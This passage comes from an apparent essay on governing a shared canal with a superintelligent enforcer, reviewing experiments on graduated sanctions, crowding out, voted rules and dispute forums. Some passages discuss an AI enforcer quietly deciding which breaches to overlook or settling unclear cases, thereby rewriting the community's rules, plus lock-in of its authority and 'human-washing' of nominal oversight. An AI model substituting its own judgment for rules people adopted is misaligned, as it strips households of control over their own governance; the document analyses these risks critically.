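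The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game, then trained the AI system on these simulated players to maximize their total earnings. The first experiment tested four ways of dividing the pool, each with 40 groups of new human players. An equal rule gave everyone the same share. A proportional rule divided the pool in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round. A mixed rule averaged these two. In the remaining groups, the AI system decided how much to offer each player.

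| Who or what divided the pool | Games that reached round 40 with anyone still receiving offers | Games that reached it with all four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed rule | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional rule | 60% | 0% |
| AI system | 65% | about 36% |

Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing received nothing in the next round, so he had nothing to return and stayed out for good. The AI system also cut off players who returned nothing, but typically for only one to five rounds. It then made them a more generous offer, which seemed to draw them back into cooperating. It was stricter when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total under the AI system than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal. However, the AI system kept all four players in the game only slightly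 more often than the mixed rule did.

This matters for graduated sanctions because it suggests a reason for leniency besides the risk of mistaken accusations. Although the system saw exactly what every player returned, a long exclusion would have removed someone who could have helped refill the pool. The canal has the same problem if the penalty for stealing water is to lose water for the rest of the season, because a family without a harvest can't pay its dues. But the AI system varied its offers in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from forgiving people quickly.

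Koster and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that imitated the AI system. It mixed the equal and proportional rules, giving the equal rule a weight of (*R*/200)²², where *R* is the size of the pool. A player who had just returned nothing would be offered 50 units from a full pool, about 15 if the pool held 190, about 4 if it held 180, and almost nothing if it held 150. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the AI system, and their earnings were more equal. In a third, with 80 groups under each, players earned more under a retrained AI system but preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand and were more willing to play under again.

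That preference may partly reflect what the players knew. The researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked, but told those under the AI system only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. A superintelligence could face the same problem if nobody could follow how it calculated each fine. The experiment suggests that a community could have the system search for a good schedule of penalties and then adopt a simpler version that its members understand, perhaps with a small loss of income.

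The players were strangers from Britain and the United States who met online for less than an hour, with small sums at stake. They could not talk or vote, and they did not depend on one another afterwards. The AI system also decided how much everyone received, which gave it more power than an enforcer of the households' own rules would have.

### Fining a household or locking its gate

Suppose one extra turn would save a household's dying crop, worth 80, but make the others lose 57. If the household takes the turn and pays them a fine of 57, it is 23 better off and they lose nothing. If the superintelligence keeps the gate locked, the others keep their 57 but the crop dies, which leaves the group 23 worse off than with the fine.

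Perfect detection and perfect prevention can have different results, but only if breaking the rule is sometimes worth the fine. Nobody would pay 300 to save a crop worth 80, so a certain fine of 300 prevents the violation. Escalating fines can cause the same problem. If the third fine in a season is 120, a family that has already had two emergencies will let the third crop die, because the fine is more than the crop is worth. Graduated sanctions are based on the idea that repeat violations show bad faith, but sometimes they result from bad luck.

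Like any price, such a fine favours people with money, and a poor household with a dying crop may be unable to pay until the harvest. Letting people give up later turns or work on the canal instead would reduce this advantage. The fine would also have to rise in a drought, when each lost hour of water harms other households more. Some households may also come to see an extra turn as something they have bought, which could make them less reluctant to take one.

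Blocking a violation is better than fining it afterwards when the harm would be too great or too permanent for anyone to pay for. For example, if someone is about to rinse a pesticide tank in a canal, a later fine will not protect the families downstream who drink the water.

### Whether some breaches should go unpunished

Some legal scholars doubt that all laws should be enforced completely, even where technology makes it possible. Jonathan Zittrain raised the issue in *The Future of the Internet* (2008), when companies were beginning to control devices remotely after selling them. In one of his examples, an American court hearing a patent case ordered a satellite-television company to disable video recorders already in customers' homes. In the same year, Christina Mulligan argued in *Perfect Enforcement of Law* that complete enforcement by technology suits some laws and not others.

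Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and colleagues defended slack in enforcement more directly in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015). They argued that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming officials would use discretion and show leniency, so full enforcement makes those laws harsher than intended. Timo Rademacher asked in the title of a 2020 article whether people need a right to violate the law.

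Lenient enforcement can help a group when a rule is too broad. Suppose the households on the canal forbid anyone to touch another household's gate, and neighbours do so 50 times in a season. In 45 cases they close a gate that someone forgot, which saves 10 each time. In the other five they steal, which causes a loss of 30 each time. Stopping all 50 prevents a loss of 150 but forgoes savings of 450, so the group ends up 300 worse off than if it had stopped none. A human guard would avoid this by ignoring the helpful neighbours.

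A superintelligence could ignore these cases too, and probably recognise them more reliably. But it would then be deciding what the rule meant, and its decisions could gradually replace the rule the households adopted. It could instead report the 45 cases and propose an exception for the meeting to accept or reject.

Disobedience can also expose a bad rule. A former detective in the Japanese village of Hirano recalled finding thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on the closed mountain. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. Their penalty was a donation to the village school. A system that detected every breach would also have found them, and the size of the crowd would have been just as informative. But if it had physically kept them off the mountain or charged each a ruinous fine, they would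 have stayed at home and lost the vegetables.

One reply to these arguments is that leniency is rarely shared equally. Suppose the fine for stealing a turn is 60, and a guard overlooks eight in ten thefts by his relatives but only two in ten by everyone else. His relatives expect to pay 12 for water worth 30, while the others expect to pay 48, so the fine deters only the others. A superintelligence that treated everyone alike would end this privilege. It would also expose the guard's relatives to the effects of a bad rule, and they might then vote to change it.

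Another reply is that a community should repeal bad rules openly instead of relying on guards to overlook them. That is right for rules whose faults members can see in advance, such as a ban that no longer serves a purpose. It is less convincing when a rule usually works well but fails in a case nobody foresaw, or when it hurts only a few households that can't win a vote and whose only relief may have been a guard's discretion.

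These replies make a good case against secret and unequal leniency, but they do not show that every breach deserves the full penalty. The households can let a recorded breach pass under a published rule that applies to everyone, which gives them most of the benefit of leniency without the favouritism. This would not satisfy someone who thinks people should have some freedom to act unobserved, because no schedule of fines can restore that freedom if the system monitors everything.

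### A schedule for the canal

Better detection makes wrongful fines rare and large fines unnecessary. The households still need to be lenient in cases of hardship, keep offenders in the group and find out when a rule is bad. Better detection also lets them separate compensation from punishment.

Every household that took an extra turn could owe 57 to the others, in money, work or later turns. A household that had not declared an emergency beforehand would owe a further 5 the first time, 20 the second and 60 the third. The compensation alone would exceed the 30 that an ordinary theft is worth, so stealing would no longer be profitable even with a small first penalty. If the detector raised false alarms on 1 per cent of turns, innocent households would owe 620 in every 1,000 turns, even at the lowest penalty. At 0.01 per cent, they would owe about 6. Human guards could not have made this schedule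 work while charging innocent households so little.

Old offences would need to drop off the record. Suppose a household takes three undeclared turns a season. Guards who catch one in ten would take about ten seasons on average to record three offences, while a superintelligence that catches every one would take a single season. If the community kept its old penalties, the household would therefore reach the harshest ones ten times as fast. The system should not expel anyone automatically, whatever their record, because expulsion is a decision about membership.

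The figures are invented, and nobody has tried such a schedule with an enforcer that catches every violation, so the households would have to watch how people responded. Many declared emergencies in an ordinary year would suggest that the turns no longer match the crops. If the same poor families keep giving up later turns, they may be building up a water debt they can't clear, much like the players whom the proportional rule shut out. If nobody breaks a rule or asks for an exception, the penalties may be so heavy that people would rather lose a crop than reveal that the rule is wrong.

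## Checking whether outside enforcement weakens voluntary cooperation

An outside incentive, such as a fine, can crowd out part of a household's own reluctance to steal water. Calculations of fines usually ignore this effect and treat the reluctance as fixed, so that any fine adds to it. If enforcement by a superintelligence crowded out that reluctance, households might keep every rule it enforced and still become worse at cooperating.

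### Why enforcement might backfire

Enforcement can signal distrust. A family that has always waited its turn may take a locked gate to mean that its neighbours think it is a thief, and stop doing favours for them. A fine can also look like a price. A household that was ashamed to take its neighbours' water may feel that paying a fine of 5 settles the matter. People may also come to see the resource as the enforcer's responsibility. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) cites Axel Ostmann's argument that outside control can have this effect and so relieve users of their sense of obligation to one another.

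These explanations suggest different remedies. Households that asked for the enforcer themselves would have less reason to feel distrusted. Locking the canal gate instead of fining households would keep them from treating a fine as the price of extra water. Neither remedy would stop households from leaving the canal to the superintelligence, because they would correctly believe that it guards the canal better than they do.

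Much of the early evidence concerns payments. In one study that Cardenas and his co-authors cite, former blood donors in Denver and Kansas City gave again substantially more often when they were not offered money. In another, Swiss residents were about twice as willing to accept nuclear waste in their community without compensation as with it.

### Talking and self-chosen penalties

Ostrom ran laboratory experiments on how people use a shared resource without enforcement. Each player divided tokens between the resource and an activity with a fixed return. In her 1998 lecture on the tragedy of the commons, she reports that players with 10 tokens per round achieved 37 per cent of the available gain. Players with 25 tokens, who could overuse the resource more heavily, achieved −3 per cent.

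*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested ways players could limit overuse themselves. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could repeatedly penalise one another. A third set talked once and could penalise one another afterwards. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that in laboratory experiments communication alone reduced overuse and raised players' joint earnings, although game theory predicts that unenforceable promises make no difference.

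The findings on penalties are less consistent. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports an experiment in which letting players punish one another raised neither cooperation nor the yield, whether or not they could also make agreements. The agreements worked much better. These experiments are a reason for a community with a superintelligence to keep holding meetings, even if its members no longer need to discuss the gates. They do not show how people respond to punishment by an outsider, since the players did all the punishing themselves.

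### Firewood in rural Colombia

Cardenas and his co-authors tested outside enforcement directly in the summer of 1998. They recruited 112 people from three areas of rural Colombia (Encino, Quindío and Nuquí) where households depend on local forests. Most had lived in the same village nearly all their lives and had fewer than six years of schooling. The participants played for money in 14 groups of eight and earned, on average, slightly more than a day's minimum wage.

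In each round, every player privately divided eight months between gathering firewood and paid work. Gathering firewood benefited the gatherer but caused erosion that spoiled everybody's water. The group would do best if each of the eight players spent one month in the forest, earning 645 points apiece. A player who then switched to eight months would earn 891, a gain of 246, while the other seven would drop to 583 each, a combined loss of 434. If every player pursued only their own gain, each would spend six months in the forest and earn about 155.

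The groups first played 8 to 11 rounds without talking. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds, but could not make threats or promise cash. The other five still could not talk, but a new regulation limited everyone to one month. After each round, the organisers rolled a die, and if it came up even, they drew one of the eight players for inspection. Each player therefore had a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round. The fine was 100 points for each month over the limit.

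| Rounds | Months in the forest, regulated groups | Points earned, regulated groups | Months in the forest, talking groups | Points earned, talking groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three before the change | 4.13 | 403 | 4.40 | 369 |
| First three after it | 2.60 | 537 | 3.70 | 455 |
| Last three | 4.13 | 366 | 3.54 | 470 |

In the first regulated round, the average time in the forest fell below two months. Players then learned that fines were rare and saw from the group totals that others were breaking the rule. By the end they were spending as long in the forest as before, and earning less after fines. The groups that talked improved and stayed that way.

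Cardenas and his co-authors measured crowding out by comparing each player's choice with the one that would have earned him the most, given what the others did. In the last three rounds before the regulation, players spent an average of 3.53 fewer months in the forest than their most profitable choice. In the last three rounds under the regulation, the gap was only 1.66 months. Part of this drop is automatic, because the risk of a fine lowers the most profitable choice. If the other seven players spend a total of 35 months in the forest, a selfish player does best with seven or eight months without the rule, but five with it. Clearer evidence of crowding out is that players took as much firewood as before, even though they now risked a fine.

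The result depends heavily on a few groups and on when the game stopped. One of the five regulated groups came close to full compliance and earned 641 points per round at the end, while the other four earned 296. Over all nine regulated rounds analysed, average earnings were higher than before regulation (449 against 377) because of the early rounds. No group played on without either change, so the study cannot show how much cooperation would have faded anyway, although it had been fairly steady before the changes.

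The experiment's main limitation as evidence about a superintelligence is that its enforcement was weak. A player who spent eight months in the forest was seven months over the limit and faced a fine of 700 points, or 100 for each extra month. With a 1 in 16 chance of inspection, his expected fine was only about 44 points, far less than the 246 he could gain by breaking the limit when everyone else complied. Cardenas and his co-authors deliberately made enforcement this weak to resemble the regulation that such villages actually face. If the organisers had inspected everybody in every round, the same fine would have made compliance the most profitable choice whatever the others did, because an extra month over the limit never earned more than 49 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a rule that outsiders impose and barely enforce, but we can learn little from it about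 whether people would obey an enforcer that detects every violation.

### Rules that people voted for

Outside enforcement may do less harm if the community chose it. Farmers tend to break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, but such farmers may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) presents a way to separate the effect of choosing the rules from the effect of already being cooperative.

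In the experiment, 276 students played a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four, with a new partner drawn from the group each round. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 60 and left the cooperator with 10. After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would cut the 60 to 48. The computer then decided at random whether to count the group's votes or to ignore them and impose or withhold the fine itself. This allowed a comparison of players who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group's vote had decided it. The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the next round.

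| How the player had voted | Fine, by vote | Fine, imposed | No fine, by vote | No fine, imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |

Among players who had voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the group adopted it by vote than when it was imposed. Among those who had voted against it, how the fine was adopted made no difference in that round. The imposed fine raised cooperation in both groups, so it did not crowd out cooperation, but its effect on supporters was smaller than that of the chosen fine.

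The computer fined every player who defected against a cooperator, but the fine was small. A player could expect to gain by cooperating only if he thought his partner was at least 94 per cent likely to cooperate too, so cooperation still depended heavily on trust. With a larger fine, nearly everyone would probably cooperate regardless of who had chosen it, and the effect of the vote would be harder to see.

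*The Democracy Effect* reanalyzed the same data with a different statistical method and confirmed the result. It found no such effect in a second experiment, in which people did real work and nobody's pay depended on anyone else's effort. Choosing the rule may therefore matter mainly where people depend on one another, as they do on a canal. That fits DeCaro's finding that voting and enforcement worked best together.

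A vote does not always make a rule the community's own. In *Breaking the elected rules in a field experiment on forestry resources* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2013), villagers and students in Colombia and Thailand played in groups of five, cutting trees from a shared forest. After ten rounds, each group voted for one of three rules that the researchers had written. The lottery and rotation rules let two players cut in each round, while the quota let everyone cut up to two trees. A die roll then decided whether an inspector came, with a one-in-six chance, and anyone caught breaking the rule had to return the harvest and pay three more.

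After the vote, the forest had an average of 50 trees standing instead of 35. But when the rules forbade cutting, Colombian villagers cut anyway 70 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 43 to 65 per cent for Thai villagers and less than half for students in both countries. Among villagers who had chosen the rotation, those who trusted their neighbours more broke the rule less often in Thailand but more often in Colombia.

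When Janssen and colleagues returned a year later, they learned that many Colombian villagers had seen the rules as an outsider's, even though they had voted for them. In one forest village, people made their own rules for land they owned collectively and thought it acceptable to ignore anyone else's. Trust there may have meant confidence that neighbours would not object to rule-breaking. Janssen and colleagues do not regard this as crowding out, because rule-breaking was frequent from the first round after the vote and stayed that way. Players also gained by breaking a rule, as in the firewood game.

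A superintelligence that drafts three schedules and lets the households pick one could face the same difficulty. Similarly, in Björn Vollan's experiment with 210 farmers in South Africa and Namibia, a restrictive penalty reduced cooperation where people had little self-determination and trust was high. Compliance rose with support for the rule.

### When an outside incentive ends

The field evidence on what happens afterwards comes mostly from schemes that pay people to conserve forest. Moros, Vélez and colleagues (2022), in *Temporary PES do not crowd out and may crowd in lab-in-the-field forest*, tested whether people become less willing to conserve once such payments stop. In 2019 and 2021, they had 676 Colombian farmers play a game in which each chose how much to contribute to conservation. Some farmers received payments, individually or as a group, and these later ended for all or only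 some of them.

Farmers conserved at least as much after the payments ended as before they began. In the groups that never received payments, conservation declined over the session. The payments therefore seem to have left farmers more willing to conserve than they would otherwise have been, at least for the rest of the session.

Moros and her co-authors also list 11 earlier studies in which payments ended. Nine found no crowding out afterwards. In Mexico, conservation declined, and in Ecuador it persisted where the risk of deforestation was low but not where it was high. An experiment with 1,200 forest users in five countries found that people conserved more after the payments ended, especially if they had been able to talk with one another.

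This is substantial evidence that outside incentives don't always do lasting damage, but it concerns payments, and people may resent a fine in a way they would not resent a payment. Payments can also leave something useful behind. Farmers in Nicaragua and Colombia used them to plant trees on their pastures and kept up the practice, which could stay profitable after the payments ended. A locked gate, by contrast, gives a household no new reason to wait its turn once someone removes the lock.

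### What perfect enforcement would hide

An invented example shows why crowding out would look different under a superintelligence. Suppose a stolen turn is worth 30 to a household, but its reluctance to steal counts for 35, so it waits its turn. An outside enforcer then introduces a fine of 60, and the household's reluctance falls to 20.

| Situation | Reluctance | Expected fine | Total | Does it steal? |
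|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 35 | 0 | 35 | No |
| Enforcer catches 1 theft in 16 | 20 | 3.75 | 23.75 | Yes |
| Enforcer catches every theft | 20 | 60 | 80 | No |
| Enforcer has left | 20 | 0 | 20 | Yes |

An enforcer that catches more than one theft in six deters enough theft to offset people's lost reluctance to steal. Compliance with a superintelligence as enforcer therefore need not fall, and the gate records would look excellent. The damage to voluntary cooperation would appear in matters the system does not enforce, and once it stops enforcing.

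Cardenas and his co-authors describe a similar experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Players contributed to a common fund, and the rules then reassigned everyone's payoffs at random. Since no player could know whose payoff he would get, even a selfish player did best by contributing the efficient amount. Contributions rose as intended, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer found strong evidence that players had become more self-interested. The parallel is only partial because the players did not face an enforcer.

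Enforcement could reduce goodwill in unenforced matters, and that loss could outweigh the gain from preventing theft. Suppose enforcement at the canal gates prevents ten thefts a season, which saves the group 270. The twenty households also owe eight days of maintenance each, or 160 days in total, worth 10 a day. If attendance falls from 95 to 75 per cent because people now see the canal as the system's responsibility, the group loses 32 days of work, worth 320. The superintelligence could enforce attendance too, but people might then turn up and work slowly. Each extension of enforcement would leave less for people to do willingly, and some useful acts, such as warning a neighbour that his bank is about to give way, are hard to require.

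Perfect enforcement also stops households from learning whom they can trust. Suppose that half the households are honest and the other half steal on one turn in five when nobody stops them. Without enforcement, a neighbour who has not stolen in ten turns is about 90 per cent likely to be honest, because a thief would go that long without stealing only 11 per cent of the time. If the gates are locked, nobody can steal, so the neighbour is still 50 per cent likely to be honest however many turns pass. When the locks are removed, even honest households may start stealing because they expect others to.

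Such crowding out would weaken the safeguard of having the system's authority expire unless the households renew it. If households would take all 100 chances to steal in a season without the system, voting to end its authority would leave each household 135 worse off. They might keep renewing an enforcer they disliked because they no longer trusted one another not to steal without it, so the system could become locked in even though it obeyed every vote.

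Outside enforcement could also strengthen voluntary cooperation. After ten years without a theft, people may wait their turn out of habit, and old feuds over water may have ended. The forest payments provide some evidence for this, but only over short periods and with a different kind of incentive.

### A test that a designer could run

A designer could test whether enforcement weakens voluntary cooperation by suspending it temporarily. The month each season when the households run the canal themselves could serve as both test and practice. A few days would be too short, since behaviour in Colombia kept changing for several experimental rounds after the rules changed. The households would also need to believe that the system would not later punish anyone for what it detected during the test. Paper counters on the gates could record water thefts while the system's sensors were off.

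The designer has to compare theft during the suspension with theft before enforcement began, and with theft on similar canals that never had an enforcer. Comparing it with theft under perfect enforcement can't show crowding out, because theft is then zero and will nearly always rise when enforcement is suspended. Suppose that at the start, people stole on 10 per cent of the occasions when they could, on both kinds of canal. Three years later, the rate is 16 per cent during the suspension on the enforced canals and 14 per cent on the others. Of the 6-point increase on the enforced canals, 4 points would have happened anyway, perhaps because of drought, and enforcement accounts for the other 2. If theft on the other canals had stayed at 10 per cent, enforcement would account for all 6.

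One canal cannot provide this evidence. If theft rates across canals have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a study needs 32 canals with enforcement and 32 without for a 5-point difference in average theft rates to be twice its standard error. A lottery among communities that want enforcement could decide which get it first and which wait three years.

The designer should also count acts of cooperation that nobody enforces, such as turning up for maintenance, reporting leaks, and closing a gate for a neighbour. The counting should start before enforcement does. Someone other than the superintelligence should keep the counts, and the superintelligence should never act on them, because people who think it is grading their helpfulness may help only for that reason.

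Comparing communities that chose enforcement with those that refused it would be misleading, because communities that refuse may already cooperate well, or may distrust outsiders as the Colombian villagers did. To test whether choosing the enforcement itself affects cooperation, the designer could ask each community to approve two enforcement schedules and say which it prefers. Because each community would have approved both, no community would have to live under a schedule it had rejected. The vote would decide the schedule in half the communities, and a coin toss would decide it in the rest. The designer could then compare communities that got their preferred schedule by vote with those that got theirs by chance.

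If attendance falls or theft during suspensions rises well above the level on the other canals, the households could take back part of the work, such as deciding whom to fine. Allowing more time for meetings would be an easy first step, since talking helped so much in the experiments. If the tests show no harm, the designer should still repeat them every few years, since the harm may not appear until a new generation takes over.

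## Settling disputes

If the households decide whom to fine, they also need somewhere to argue about those decisions. Ostrom's sixth principle is that users can settle disputes with one another or with their officials at a quick and cheap local forum. A superintelligence could hear a case faster and more cheaply than any forum she studied, so this principle looks like one of the easiest to give up.

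Ostrom thought that even users who mean to obey the rules need a forum, because no rule is clear in every case. Her example is a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to clean the canals before the rainy season. A household might send a small child or a man over 70, stop after four hours, or clean only the stretch beside its own field, and still claim to have complied. If nobody can rule on such cases, households that send a strong worker feel cheated and stop doing so, until the work no longer gets done. People who forget the day or fall ill also need an acceptable way to make up for it, or they may come to see the rule as unfair.

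A forum does not guarantee success. More than half of the failed communities for which Cox's team had data also had one.

### How the Valencia court works

The judges of Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, are the elected heads of the canals, called syndics. Each must own and farm land that his canal waters. Ostrom counted seven canals with a seat on the court, while the court's own account, *Operation*, gives eight.

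1. A canal guard summons the accused farmer for the following Thursday at noon.
2. The bailiff calls out the canals in the order in which they take water from the river. Anyone accused comes forward with the guard of his canal.
3. The guard presents the complaint or introduces the farmer who made it, and the president asks the accused for his answer. Both sides speak for themselves, in Valencian. They may call witnesses or ask for an inspection of the spot.
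4. The judges deliberate in front of the parties. The syndic of the canal concerned takes no part. If the accused belongs to a canal on one bank of the river, syndics from the other bank propose the verdict.
5. The president announces whether the accused is guilty. The canal's ordinances set the penalty, and its syndic carries it out.

Rulings of the Tribunal de las Aguas cannot be appealed. The court says its longest delay is 21 days, which occurs only when the accused fails to appear. It charges no fees and the syndics judge without pay, so the accused pays only the guard's or bailiff's travel expenses, plus any penalty and damages. The regional government subsidised the court in 2025, and its order, the Generalitat Valenciana's *Resolució de la consellera de Justícia i Administració Pública*, cites an article of the Spanish constitution that provides for customary and traditional courts.

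Hundreds of water disputes arise each year, but only 20 to 25 reach the court. Many farmers dislike appearing before the crowd that gathers to watch, so they have a reason to settle with their neighbours before Thursday's hearing.

Other Spanish irrigators organised their courts differently. In Murcia, Ostrom reports, officials put the names of all the syndics and inspectors into two bowls and draw five syndics and two inspectors each month. Orihuela has a single judge, who first tries to get the parties to agree.

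### What a free arbitrator would change

Suppose Ana, on the canal with twenty households, lends Bruno her turn, and he promises her his next one. Before that turn comes, the canal bank breaks and the households cancel the rest of the round. When the water returns, Bruno keeps his turn because he thinks the debt ended with the cancelled round. Ana disagrees and opens her gate during his turn. A turn is worth 30 to either of them.

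Ana and Bruno agree on every fact, but the canal's rules do not mention lent turns. Perhaps Bruno still owed her the water, perhaps the debt had lapsed and she owes him 30, or perhaps they should bear 15 each, since neither of them broke the bank. If they disagreed about when the gate opened, a superintelligence could settle the matter at once, at least as well as any local panel. In this case, it could report how other canals treat lent turns and predict that people will lend less often if debts can lapse, but the households would still have to choose which rule they want.

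If a superintelligence could settle disputes instantly and for free, Ostrom's reason for local forums, that they are quick and cheap, would no longer apply. A forum would still be necessary because the rules are ambiguous. A superintelligence that settled every unclear case would in effect be writing the canal's rules, just as it would if it chose which breaches to overlook.

Predictable rulings would also affect how people negotiate. Ostrom describes a lawsuit that the city of Pasadena brought in 1937 against 31 other water producers over the Raymond Basin, a groundwater basin near Los Angeles. The court's expert did not report until 1943, at a cost of about $53,000. He found that they were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could yield only 21,900. In Ostrom's simplified version of the bargaining, landowners above the basin pumped 12,000 acre-feet and everyone else 18,000,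 and the total had to fall to 22,000. Legal doctrines conflicted, so nobody knew how the judge would divide the reduction.

| Outcome | Landowners | Other pumpers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favours the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favours the other pumpers | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

Within six months, all but two of the parties had agreed to a proportional cut. One of the two joined later, and the judge adopted the agreement over the other's objections.

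A superintelligence could have helped by supplying the expert's report in an afternoon. But if it had also announced that it would rule for the landowners, they would have had no reason to accept 8,800 when they could get 12,000. Compromise was attractive to both sides because neither knew what the ruling would be. An arbitrator could preserve some of that incentive by reporting the facts first and withholding its view of the merits until the parties had tried to agree.

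### Why people might settle their own quarrels

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie argued in *Conflicts as Property* (1977) that a conflict is valuable and belongs to the people in it, and that lawyers and other professionals had taken conflicts away from them. He contrasted Scandinavian courts, where the parties hardly speak, with a hearing he had seen in Tanzania about a broken engagement. The former couple sat in the middle of the room, their relatives and friends joined in, and the judges stayed in the background. Christie thought the greatest loss from professional courts was that people no longer discussed what their norms should be.

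If Ana and Bruno argue their case before the other 18 households, everyone learns that lent turns can cause trouble, and the meeting may adopt a rule about them. A superintelligence could settle the case privately in a second, but then only Ana and Bruno would learn the answer. It could publish its reasons, but people who read them would not have to defend their own view of the decision to a neighbour. Christie's claim is plausible, though he argued for it in an essay and did not measure what communities learn from their quarrels.

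In *Order without Law* (1991), the American legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how ranchers and other residents of Shasta County, California, dealt with stray cattle largely without courts. In some parts of the county, the law made a cattle owner liable for the damage his animals did on a neighbour's unfenced land, and in others it generally did not. Ellickson found that residents ignored the difference and often got the law wrong. They thought a good neighbour was responsible for his animals wherever he lived.

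Residents also kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom. A man whose cattle had trampled a garden might make up for it months later by helping mend a fence. People let small imbalances stand, but someone who never made amends faced gossip, then complaints, and eventually threats to harm his animals. Residents rarely sued, and many thought it unneighbourly even to ask for money.

An arbitrator that is free and easy to use could weaken such habits merely by being available. Suppose Ana would find talking to Bruno unpleasant, but spending a morning at court much worse. She talks to him first. If she could easily get a free ruling instead, she could avoid the conversation, and so could everybody else. The households would lose practice at settling quarrels, which they would need during the month each season when they run the canal themselves. A one-week wait before the system accepts a case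 would restore some of the reason to talk, except when a crop is dying.

Shasta's residents expected to remain neighbours for years and usually had something to offer one another. Custom gives less protection to a newcomer or a tenant who cannot return favours.

### Being heard by a machine

Psychologists have found that people care about how a decision is made as well as whether it goes their way. In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested this in an experiment where an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could comment before the target was set, some only after it was final, and others not at all. Those who commented too late to affect the target still thought the procedure fairer than those who never commented did, but less fair than those who commented in time did.

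If an arbitrator could predict everything Ana was going to say, letting her speak would not change its ruling, and she would be in the same position as the students who spoke too late. The experiment suggests that she would value the hearing somewhat even then, but it does not show whether she would still value it after twenty such hearings.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people value a hearing before a machine. In September 2020, they asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man who lost a claim for a refund on a camera, was refused bail, or got the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A person or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and the reasoning was easy or hard to follow. The text described both kinds of judge as highly accurate. Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment in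 March 2021, with 5,086 people, used only the bail case.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on rating, 2020 | Effect on rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Reasoning that is easy to follow | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The hearing raised the algorithm's rating about as much as the human judge's, which is some evidence against a claim in The Nation (2026) that robot judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. In the second experiment, an algorithm that held a hearing and reasoned clearly scored about as well as a human judge who did neither. But a local panel on a canal would also hear both sides and explain its decision, and when the human judge and the algorithm both did so, people still rated the human higher.

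Chen and colleagues also estimated how much each of several factors explained the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, while whether the judge understood John accounted for 12 per cent and whether John had a chance to speak for only 2 per cent. If that is right, a superintelligence could close much of the gap by building up a good record. However, these estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment could not check. The participants were also reading about a stranger's case, rather than settling a dispute with a neighbour they would see again.

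Later studies added a human who reviews the machine's recommendation. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a study with 7,651 participants, found that this arrangement eliminated the gap overall, though only partly among Black liberals. It did so even when the human barely looked at the case. The study uses the term "human-washing" for the danger that nominal oversight can make a flawed process look legitimate. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also found that people viewed hybrid decisions much like human ones. A community therefore can't tell from its members' satisfaction whether its panel is really deciding anything.

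In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft award. These disputes are between firms that have agreed to the procedure, and most depend on a written contract. A quarrel between neighbours about a spoken promise is harder to decide from documents.

A machine can also help people agree without ruling on their dispute. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2024 on a language model that read the opinions of small groups in Britain, drafted a shared statement and revised it after criticism. More than 5,000 people took part. In one comparison, participants preferred the model's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and groups moved closer together after using the model. The human mediators were ordinary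 participants, not professionals, and the groups discussed public questions such as the voting age, not harms that members had done to one another, such as the loss of a crop. The model was much weaker than those of 2026, so its drafting skill understates what a superintelligence could do, but better drafting might not make people more willing to keep an agreement they did not write.

### When neighbours are bad judges

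The case for local forums assumes that they treat people fairly. Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, says it appointed its first woman judge only in late 2025, after centuries of sittings. A farmer in his forties has complained that most of its members are over 60. At Santa Clara Pueblo, the council that had made the membership rule also served as the court for the family the rule excluded.

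Richard Delgado and four co-authors argued in 1985 that people are more likely to act on prejudice in an informal setting than in a formal court, where the ceremony reminds them to be fair. Owen Fiss had argued the year before, in *Against Settlement*, that a party who needs money quickly will settle for less than he is owed. A poor household on the canal could likewise settle for too little in a dispute with a neighbour whose tractor it needs to borrow.

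Such bias is hard to detect in single cases because the rule was unclear. Suppose each side is right five times in ten quarrels between well-connected and poorly connected households, but the panel sides with the well-connected eight times. The poorly connected lose three turns they deserved, worth 90. A coin toss would favour the well-connected at least eight times in ten about 5 per cent of the time, so ten cases are weak evidence of bias. The same proportion over 40 cases would almost never happen by chance. A superintelligence could keep and publish this count even if it never decided a case.

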